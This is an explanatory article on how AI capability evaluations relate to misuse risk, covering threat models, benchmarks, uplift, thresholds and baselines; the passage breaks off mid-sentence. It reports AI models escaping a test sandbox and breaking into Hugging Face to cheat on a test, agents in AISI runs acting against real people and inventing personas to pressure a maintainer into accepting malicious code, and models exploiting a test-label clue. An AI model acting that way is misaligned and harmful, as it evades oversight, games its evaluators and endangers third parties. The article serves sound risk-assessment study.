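# Measuring what AI models can do and anticipating how they could be misused

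## The difference between what a model can do and how it could be misused

Before releasing a new AI model, companies test whether it can do things like write working software, answer questions about viruses, or find flaws in a computer system. How people could use those abilities to cause harm is a separate question. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, drew this distinction in a post on X on 27 December 2025 (quoted in Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). He wrote that OpenAI had "a strong foundation of measuring growing capabilities" but now needed "more nuanced understanding and measurement of how those capabilities could be abused", along with ways to limit the damage both in its products and in the world.

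Altman was advertising for someone to run Preparedness, OpenAI's work on severe risks from its most capable models, for $555,000 a year plus equity. According to the listing, OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness*, that person would be in charge of testing capabilities, working out how severe harm could come about, and managing the measures meant to prevent it. The head would also ensure that test results informed decisions about launching models. Tang reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* that Altman named Dylan Scandinaro to the post on 3 February 2026. Scandinaro came from a safety team at Anthropic, a rival company.

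By mid-August Scandinaro no longer held it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and given its subjects to senior staff elsewhere in the company. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports the company's reply that the team still exists and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the division of the work by subject is undisputed.

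Connecting knowledge of what a model can do with knowledge of how it could be misused is a job in itself. Another listing, OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, offers $325,000 a year to someone who will describe how severe harms could happen, forecast them, and work with the people who run capability tests so that the tests cover those harms.

### Basic terms

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under set conditions, whether or not anyone would use it that way. For example, an evaluator might give a model a short program with a hidden flaw and ask it to find the flaw. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a hundred of these programs with a point for each flaw found, which lets people compare models. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test, for example how well a score on these programs predicts the model's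 ability to find flaws in a real bank's software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, cautions that test conditions differ from real use to varying degrees.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses a model to cause. A threat actor is a person or group who might do this, and analysts describe threat actors by their aims, skills and resources. Suppose the threat actor is a small gang that wants to defraud pensioners in Germany by posing as their bank, but nobody in the gang writes German. The misuse pathway is the sequence of steps from intention to harm. The gang must find addresses, write a believable message, get a victim to pay and move the money before anyone freezes it. The bottleneck is the step at which most attempts fail. For this gang it may well be the message, since clumsy German gives the fraud away. A threat model is a written account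 of who could cause which harm, through which steps, and where a model would help.

Uplift is how much better an actor does with a model than without it. If the gang gets one reply per thousand messages when working alone and two when using a model, the model has doubled the replies. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Free translation websites have produced passable German for years, so the marginal risk here comes only from what the model does better than those websites. Zhang (2026) warns in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that such comparisons can mislead, because they need a shared baseline and people often struggle to establish one.

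Companies try to stop the gang with safeguards, measures that make misuse harder. The model may refuse to write the message. A classifier, a program that screens conversations, may flag it, and staff who monitor accounts may shut down the gang's. In red-teaming, testers try to get the message out of the model as the gang would, so that the company finds the weak points first. Many of these safeguards are lost with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside its developer's monitoring. The gang then has no account to shut down, and, as Zhang stresses, the developer cannot take the release back.

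A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it does when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds, called Critical, covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Zhang found thresholds for offensive hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in nearly all the frameworks that companies had published by April 2026.

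When data are scarce, researchers sometimes use a Delphi study, a survey in which experts give estimates, see or discuss one another's reasons, and estimate again. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ran one with nine cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The experts debated the contentious points between two rounds of estimates.

### Misuse and unauthorised action

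A model can also cause harm when no one has asked it to. In 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two pathways to severe harm. In one, malicious people use Astra to attack well-defended systems. In the other, the model itself takes actions that nobody authorised.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes a case of unauthorised action by OpenAI models in July. OpenAI was running an internal test of hacking ability on some of its models, not including Astra. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. This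 was not misuse by the definition above, since no person had set out to harm Hugging Face, but the same skills would be useful to a criminal.

How a model responds to misuse and what it does unasked need to be measured separately. To test Astra's resistance to misuse, OpenAI gave it a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model past its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. To see what Astra would do unasked, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking test and left the surrounding security infrastructure as bait that a model could target instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted the infrastructure in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. Neither result implies the other. For example, a model that never strays from its instructions may still follow a criminal's.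 CSIS makes the general point that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, that is, without departing from what its developers and users intended.

Misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model also call for different remedies. Refusals and limits on access help prevent a malicious person from misusing the model. Unauthorised action calls for containment and monitoring of the model's own behaviour, and it can occur during training, before the model has any customers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to tighten isolation and network controls, which would have done little to stop a fraudster with a paid account.

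### Why a capability score does not predict misuse

*FUSE* (2026), a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, explicitly treats these capabilities as a potential for harm. The harm that results also depends on where and how a company deploys the model, what the user intends, and any filter that checks the model's output. Two models with the same score can therefore be misused to very different extents if one sits behind account checks and the other is free to download.

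Murray and colleagues, who work on quantitative risk models, call capability assessment "an imperfect proxy" for risk. They break the harm from any type of cyberattack into four factors: how many actors attempt it, how often each tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to get through all its steps, and how much damage a success does. A benchmark score bears most directly on the chance of success, and only on the steps where attackers were held back by a lack of skill. The number of actors also depends on motive, fear of arrest and whether an easier crime pays better. It can grow when a model becomes cheaper or simpler to use, even if the model's best score stays the same.

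Defenders also affect the outcome, and they can use the same models. CSIS reports that after the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. A better score on a hacking benchmark may therefore mean both more capable attackers and quicker repairs. Zhang doubts that these cancel out, since an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to guard every route. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. That judgement depends on how attackers and defenders will use the capability, which the benchmark does not measure.

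The same gap makes capability thresholds less useful. A company whose model crosses one adds safeguards, but Murray and colleagues object that the company has not measured the risk itself. It therefore cannot tell how much the safeguards have reduced that risk, or whether they are enough. A threshold is a poor estimate of how much harm to expect, but it is still useful as a trigger for caution because a company can check it before anyone has been hurt.

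The German fraud shows how much harm a modest capability can do. Translating a two-paragraph email is among the least impressive things a language model does, far from the weapons and hacking skills for which companies set their thresholds. But it lets a gang that could once write to people in one language write to people in twenty. Each message costs next to nothing, so the gang can send a great many and profit even if very few people reply. Many people could run such a scheme, and the losses add up even when each victim loses little.

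Some evidence suggests that criminals have started using AI to write malicious emails. According to TechInformed, Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that AI-generated text in such emails had doubled over two years. However, the figure does not measure how many people lost money. Part of the rise may come from fraudsters who used to write their own messages and now have a model write them, with no more victims than before.

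Uranium enrichment is an example of the opposite. A model that can explain it well would score high on a test of difficult physics and engineering. But as CSIS points out, an ordinary person who reads the explanation still has no centrifuges or fissile material and is hardly any closer to a weapon. Propaganda is a milder example from the same paper. Models can write it in any quantity, but political influence also requires an audience, which the model does not supply.

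A bottleneck depends on the actor as well as the harm. A state with trained scientists, industry and civilian reactors may already have most of what an individual lacks, so its real obstacle could be missing know-how. CSIS cites a 2025 paper in which David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI may lower that barrier. The risk would differ between the state and the individual, although the model's answer and score would be the same. Zhang therefore wants developers to specify the threat actor before they run an evaluation, and complains that they routinely leave it implicit. Bottlenecks also change over time. Once the gang's German is good enough, its obstacle may be getting the money out before the bank notices, and a model that writes better German will then add very little.

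### Seven kinds of evidence

Researchers use seven kinds of evidence to infer how people might misuse a model from what it can do. Each addresses a narrower question than how dangerous the model is, and most concern harm that has not happened. Records of real misuse are the exception, but they include only the misuse that someone noticed.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | The same question for the German fraud |
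|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | What can the model do under set conditions? | How natural is its German? |
| Threat models | Who could cause which harm, through which steps, and where would a model help? | At which step do gangs without German fail? |
| Controlled trials with people | Do people do better with the model than without it? | Do volunteers write more convincing messages with the model than with a translation website? |
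| Red-teaming | Can a determined tester get past the safeguards? | Will the model write the message for someone who keeps trying? |
| Quantitative risk models | How much harm might follow, given estimates of attempts, success and damage? | By how much might yearly losses rise? |
| Forecasts | What misuse is likely by a given date? | Will reported losses pass a stated sum by the end of next year? |
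| Records of real misuse | What have people already done with models, so far as anyone has detected it? | Which such frauds have banks, police and AI companies caught? |

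## Capability tests: what they show about misuse and what they leave out

Companies use capability tests to check whether a model has crossed one of the thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks. One threshold is the ability to help someone with basic technical training make and release a biological weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes much the same practice at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

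### How a laboratory measures a dangerous capability

The cheapest method is an automated benchmark. Software scores it, so a company can repeat the test often during training. But once the best models all score close to full marks, the benchmark is saturated and no longer shows which of them is better. OpenAI had used two sets of hacking exercises to decide whether a model reached High, the level below Critical. It has retired both because models had saturated them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on tests and safeguards that accompanied Astra's release.

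A benchmark can also contain accidental clues to its answers. In one biology test, OpenAI showed models five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without telling them that exactly one would. Some interim versions of its models inferred this from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". OpenAI noticed when it analysed the transcripts, and has since dropped the test.

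In an expert-led assessment, specialists choose a realistic problem, watch the model work on it and judge the result. This takes much longer than running a fixed set of tasks and covers fewer cases. But specialists can examine complicated situations that fixed tasks would miss, and they can tell when a success is less impressive than it looks.

Both methods depend on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that exploited only 5% of the flaws of a common type on one benchmark. A project called Naptime then built better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its steps. With this scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them when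 given several attempts.

Refusals can hide ability too. Astra scored 48% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but 63% after OpenAI adjusted for the questions the model had refused. Because a determined user may get past refusals, the Forum advises developers to keep versions with fewer restrictions for testing only. How hard testers should try depends on what the likely attackers could manage, including how much they could spend. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, that low-budget tests may lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model. AISI said that people should read any result together with the computing budget used to produce it.

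### Three types of assessment

The Forum sorts assessments into three types, which differ in cost and in how directly they bear on harm.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the company has already judged safe to release, the company may not need to assess it further. This takes little work and suits models that are less capable than the best ones. It helps less with a model that outperforms all its predecessors, and any mistake in judging the older model carries over to the new one.

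A bottleneck assessment tests for an ability that experts think attackers need but lack. OpenAI's laboratory troubleshooting test is one example. PhD scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had used themselves, altered any that came from publications, and added three questions to each about why an attempt had gone wrong. This knowledge usually comes from practice and is hard to look up. Twelve other experts then took the test, and OpenAI set its warning level at 36.4%, the score of a strong performer in that group. Astra scored 48%, well above that level.

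If a model fails such a test, the company can argue that the bottleneck is still in place. That argument doesn't hold if the experts picked the wrong bottleneck. The Forum also warns that attackers might combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical detail, to overcome an obstacle that neither model could overcome alone. A model that fails with today's tools may also pass when it is tested with next year's.

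A threat simulation assessment acts out much of an attack from start to finish. For biological weapons, beginners might work through a harmless substitute for the real procedure, some with the model and some without. In cybersecurity, an agent (a model that uses tools to work through many steps on its own) might attack a test network. The Forum considers simulations the most direct measure of risk widely available. But the organisers of a biology trial supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. Simulations are also so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every new model.

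### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two conditions, and a model that meets either one counts as Critical. Both conditions involve hardened systems, which have extra defences against attack.

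- The model can find zero-days, flaws that a system's makers do not yet know about, and turn them into working exploits, which are ways of using a flaw to break in. It has to do this without human help, for flaws of every severity, in many hardened systems of real importance.
- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

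"Cannot rule out" meant that early results were too strong for OpenAI to place Astra safely below the threshold. OpenAI had not yet found that Astra met either condition. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, and released the model two days later.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the fix, and has to build an exploit. The benchmark gives partial credit for up to 16 steps along the way and full credit if the model can run code of its choosing. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning effort setting.

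OpenAI doubted its own result because the flaws were old enough that descriptions of them may have been in Astra's training data, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled. Recalling old flaws may still be useful to someone attacking an office that has not updated its browsers for years. But contamination weakens ExploitBench as evidence that Astra can deal with flaws nobody has written about, which the first Critical condition requires.

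OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on it, against 5.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test. Contamination probably explains some of the fall from 100% to 39%, but the scores don't show how much. The newer flaws may be harder, and the two scores may not be on the same scale, since OpenAI describes the newer results in terms of how often a model managed to run its own code.

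OpenAI also had Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI systems, run its own tests. One of them, FrontierCyber, tests models on current software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. The table shows the FrontierCyber result below OpenAI's results.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component | 78.5% | 100% |
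| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 | Exploit 20 flaws too recent for Astra's training data | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into working break-ins | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software resembling OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Break into real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

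The expert-led tests come closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The specialists could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit. The specialists then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control in less than 12 hours.

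Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more restrained. Irregular agrees that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither Astra nor its predecessor solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, Elite. One of Astra's browser exploits worked while the browser's content sandbox, an important layer of protection, was switched off, so a complete attack on an ordinary browser would have needed a further step. The difficulty ratings also evidently didn't match how hard the challenges were for the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard.

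These results are compatible with OpenAI's. Astra may have needed dozens of helpers and more than a day to get into the browser, so a test with less effort could fail even if the same attack was possible. But the threshold refers to many hardened systems, and the successes that OpenAI describes in detail are against one browser and one operating system, so deciding that they were enough to meet it took judgement as well as measurement.

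### What the scores leave out

CSIS says these tests are meant to determine what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. Astra's scores measure what can be accomplished, but not who would attack whom, how often or how successfully.

Barnett and Thiergart add that a test can prove that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to. Before treating a failed test as evidence of safety, testers would have to find every route to harm that an attacker could find, and get the model to perform at least as well on each as the attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, because testers can have advantages such as access to a version of the model without safety training. The developer loses that advantage if someone steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, whose abilities are secret.

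This objection barely weakens the Critical finding on Astra, which rests on things the model did. It matters more for the tests where Astra fell short. OpenAI has four biology tests meant to show whether a model is nearing the Critical level in that field, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four. It scored 0.40 on one that involves predicting how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI had set the threshold for that test at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says choosing a threshold was difficult. A better-equipped team might get a higher score from the same model, and a different panel might have set a lower threshold.

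Attackers may also ignore a capability that a model does have. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how bad the consequences would be. A benchmark identifies the hazard and helps a little in estimating its frequency, since attackers have more reason to use a tool that works. Their decision also depends on whether the tool saves money, reaches more victims at once, is easy to use and gets past defences. The damage depends on who adopts the tool and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

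Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, or fraudulent email, which is close to the German fraud. Although ChatGPT could write fluent emails when it appeared in November 2022, the FBI detected no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. Another count of phishing rose until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, apparently because a company that gave away free web addresses had shut down. If so, phishers were short of web addresses rather than good prose. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley, who argues that scammers write implausible emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would measure a quality that these scammers don't want.

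Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested their method on chat assistants. They wrote 100 neutrally worded requests for help with individual steps in known attack techniques and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, lower than the scores alone might suggest, because the assistants sped up familiar methods but didn't save attackers much money or enable complete beginners to carry out whole attacks.

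The distinction between a model having a capability and attackers adopting it is sound, but the evidence that the risk is low is weaker. Reported phishing is only part of all phishing, and criminals may just have been slow to adopt the new tools, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge. They judged the risk to be moderate after going through a list of factors, and they were assessing models from 2024. They expected the risk to rise if models automated whole stages of an attack or made attacks much cheaper. Astra has since built exploits with almost no human direction, and Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol. By the same factors, Astra without its safeguards would rate as much more dangerous than a chat assistant from 2024. Capability tests can also record cost and ease of use, which would easily close part of the gap that Lukošiūtė and Swanda identify.

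Another criticism is that the tests leave out the user. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when people take part, they usually act as examiners. Google, for instance, asked specialists to judge whether its Gemini models answered 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats accurately. This does not show whether the answers would help someone do more than they could with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials that compare what people can do with and without a model. They would still use benchmarks to predict uplift for each new model, and would repeat the trials only as spot checks or when the prediction was worrying. But making those predictions requires data from good trials, and they say most existing trials are too small or lack proper comparison groups.

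The complaint applies more strongly to biology than to hacking, because a person with a biology question still has to do the laboratory work. In OpenAI's browser test, people contributed little more than the goal, so a beginner with the same access and budget might do nearly as well. A skilled attacker might do better than OpenAI's specialists did, because OpenAI had forbidden them to share their knowledge with the model. The test does not measure marginal risk, which would require knowing how long a good team without Astra would take to break into the same browser.

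The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is no agreed way to convert results from even the most realistic simulations into an estimate of real-world risk. There is also no agreed definition of a good evaluation, according to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a best-practice paper that advises evaluators to begin with a threat model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls frameworks for anticipating misuse "immature", particularly for models whose abilities vary with the prompt, the tools and the systems around them. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their models.

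OpenAI names three catastrophes that its cyber safeguards must prevent: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. For each, it considers whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort an attacker would need. This helps in choosing what to test and what to block, but it doesn't show how likely any of the three is. Finding 41 browser flaws is also very different from compromising a power station's control system.

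### Why companies measure capability anyway

Much of this criticism has a good reply. A company can test whether a model reaches a threshold before release, but it cannot observe what future users will do, and it can take precautions without knowing. OpenAI had no count of likely attackers when it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It still paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, tightened the protection of the model's parameters and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent.

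Barnett and Thiergart's point about failed tests is also less of a problem if the company acts on doubt. If tests can never prove that a model is harmless, it makes sense to strengthen safeguards once the company can no longer argue convincingly that the model is below the threshold. The Forum similarly favors examining too many models closely rather than too few, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests.

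Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider a version of this reply, which holds that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threats, so it is better to track many of them and treat the results as an early warning. They accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but because researchers have limited time, they would rather focus on the capabilities that attackers are likely to use. The case for broad testing is stronger for a company about to release a model, because it may be unable to undo the consequences of a mistake.

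Caution has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it warned that the extra safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems. A threshold can also be too high. OpenAI had rated none of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July as Critical. And tests may not give early warning. Barnett and Thiergart see no guarantee that a milder version of a dangerous ability will show up in one round of tests before the full version arrives in the next.

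It is hard for OpenAI to decide what the safeguards should be without knowledge of misuse. At launch, Astra would review and patch code but refused to build demonstration exploits, and OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions for defenders through a separate access programme. To choose whom to admit to such a programme and what to watch for afterwards, the company needs to understand who the attackers are and how they work, which Astra's scores do not show.

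### The cost of realistic tests

To find out what a capable attacker could do with a model, testers have to give it roughly the freedom an attacker would. When AISI did this in July 2026, the models acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI allowed internet access, since an attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

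In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond their task on the live internet and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, although it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

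The test was partly to blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve without going outside it. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement soon enough.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October AISI had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them, and could resume most of its work.

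Cutting off all internet access makes a test safer but less like a real attack. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, and OpenAI used a version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline, partly to make it harder for the model to cheat or escape. A criminal could let Astra use the internet, so the scores from these tests may understate what it could help a criminal do.

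## Threat models: tracing a path from an actor to a harm

Threat modelling starts with a harm rather than with a model's abilities. Analysts work out who could cause the harm and through which steps, then decide which of the model's abilities to test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how AI companies do this for hacking, using methods from cybersecurity and national security. Most of the procedure also works for other harms.

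### From a harm to a test

Analysts usually start with the worst outcomes they consider realistic, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. To identify these, they can study past disasters like NotPetya, malware that spread through company networks around the world in 2017, or question specialists in surveys and workshops. It helps to replace a broad category like "a cyberattack" with a specific outcome, such as shutting down one hospital's booking system for a week, because a security expert could list the steps leading to it.

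Next, they describe the people who might do it. Zhang proposes six attributes for describing them and divides each into tiers, drawing on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The table uses invented entries to show how the attributes apply to the gang behind the German fraud and to a state intelligence service.

| Attribute | The gang | The intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can use ordinary office software | Employs people who write their own tools |
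| Prior domain knowledge | Understands bank fraud, but not German | Knows the target's systems and language |
| Organisational capacity | Five friends | Hundreds of staff in specialised teams |
| Operational infrastructure | A few laptops and phones | Its own servers in several countries |
| Financial capacity | A few thousand euros | Many millions |
| Time horizon | Needs money within weeks | Can wait for years |

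None of the six covers the actor's motive, so the motive has to come from the choice of harm. Zhang compares settling the profile in advance to medical researchers committing to an analysis plan before a trial. It would prevent a company from seeing its results and then picking an attacker to suit them.

The actor's profile can change the conclusion. CSIS describes research from 2026 in which scientists used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 working viruses. This took expert researchers, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. Such models could greatly help a well-equipped laboratory, but a beginner could hardly use them. Zhang reports that in February 2026, after its own testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6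 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic would have needed different evidence to draw any conclusion about lone amateurs.

Once analysts have chosen an actor and a harm, they list the steps between them. Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain, and AI companies often borrow existing ones. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain divides an attack into stages, and MITRE ATT&CK catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use. Zhang points out that both are organised around behaviour people have already observed. They may therefore miss a route that becomes practical only with AI. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to make their threat models transparent by writing down their assumptions, including the tools and skills an attack requires.

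Threat modelers then look for the bottleneck, which can come at any stage. Reports on real break-ins help, and so do tabletop exercises, in which experts talk through an incident stage by stage. But the reports seldom cover attackers who gave up early.

To work out where a model would help, CSIS uses the terms "gate" for the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and "ladder" for everything the actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, materials and staff. Most actors already have some of these resources, and AI may add others. The key question is how far the actor remains from the gate with the model's help. The gate's height reflects how difficult the harm is to bring about, regardless of how severe it would be. CSIS also wants evaluators to record which human and physical obstacles remain and whether the same ability would help defenders.

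Finally, analysts choose a capability to test and a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a complete example for biological and chemical weapons. The harm is a terrorist attack with a known type of agent. The actor is a "novice", which OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and tests models on knowledge needed at each stage, including how to fix laboratory problems. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could have got from the tools of 2021. OpenAI may then release the model only with strong safeguards against misuse.

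### Why the bottleneck matters so much

The steps do not all count equally, though the ladder, otherwise a useful picture, suggests that they do. Some simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows why. The example assumes that the steps are independent, so success at one does not affect the chance of success at another.

Suppose an attack has five steps. Attackers succeed 90% of the time at each of the first four and 5% of the time at the last. To find the share of attempts that get through all five, multiply the chances together:

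0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.033, or 3.3%

| What the model changes | Average success per step | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 3.3% |
| One easy step rises to 100% | 75% | 3.6% |
| All four easy steps rise to 100% | 81% | 5% |
| The hard step rises to 50% | 82% | 33% |

A step that works nine times in ten can improve by a factor of only about 1.1, while the hard step can improve by a factor of 20. The last two rows have almost the same average, yet one attack succeeds more than six times as often as the other. A benchmark that averaged a model's scores across all five steps would barely distinguish the two attacks.

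In practice, the steps are seldom independent. If only experts pass the hard step, and they never fail the easy ones, then 5% of attempts succeed instead of 3.3%. Help with the easy steps doesn't raise the success rate in this case, because the people who need it still fail at the hard step.

Attackers can also try again. With a 3.3% chance of success per attempt, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. An email fraudster can make thousands of attempts, but someone who needs a rare material may get only one. A threat model should therefore include how many attempts the actor can make.

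Analysts can use this reasoning without knowing the exact percentages, as long as they know which step most people fail at. That step is easier to identify for common crimes than for attacks that hardly anyone has attempted.

### Choosing a baseline

A model's contribution also depends on what the actor would have used without it. CSIS likens its approach to the marginal-risk approach in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released a first draft in July 2024. After comments from more than 70 experts, it released a second in January 2025 with a new appendix on evaluating models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, NIST closed the consultation on the second draft on 15 March 2025. It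 does not appear to have issued a final version.

Evaluators still have to decide which existing tools to compare a model with. OpenAI uses those available in 2021, before ChatGPT. A company could instead use the best model already on the market, but then a large increase in risk could build up unnoticed over several releases. If ten models in a row each raised attackers' success rate by 10% relative to the previous model, no single increase would look alarming, but the rate would end up about 2.6 times as high.

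The 2021 baseline avoids this problem but can overstate how much a new model helps attackers. If the German-fraud gang can already download a free model that writes perfect German, a company prevents very little by making its own model refuse to write the message. Compared with 2021, the company's model still looks like a large contribution to the fraud. A fixed baseline is better for tracking how much AI as a whole has helped attackers, but to decide whether one more release would make things worse, a company needs to know what attackers can use today.

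OpenAI makes some allowance for this when it chooses safeguards. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements in that area. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

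This makes sense for a single decision, since a safeguard does little good if attackers can go elsewhere, but it becomes dangerous when companies do it repeatedly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the rival slows such a decline but does not prevent it, because OpenAI could lower its standards and still stay slightly ahead of a rival whose standards keep falling.

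### Which harms get a threat model

No company can trace every path to every harm. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

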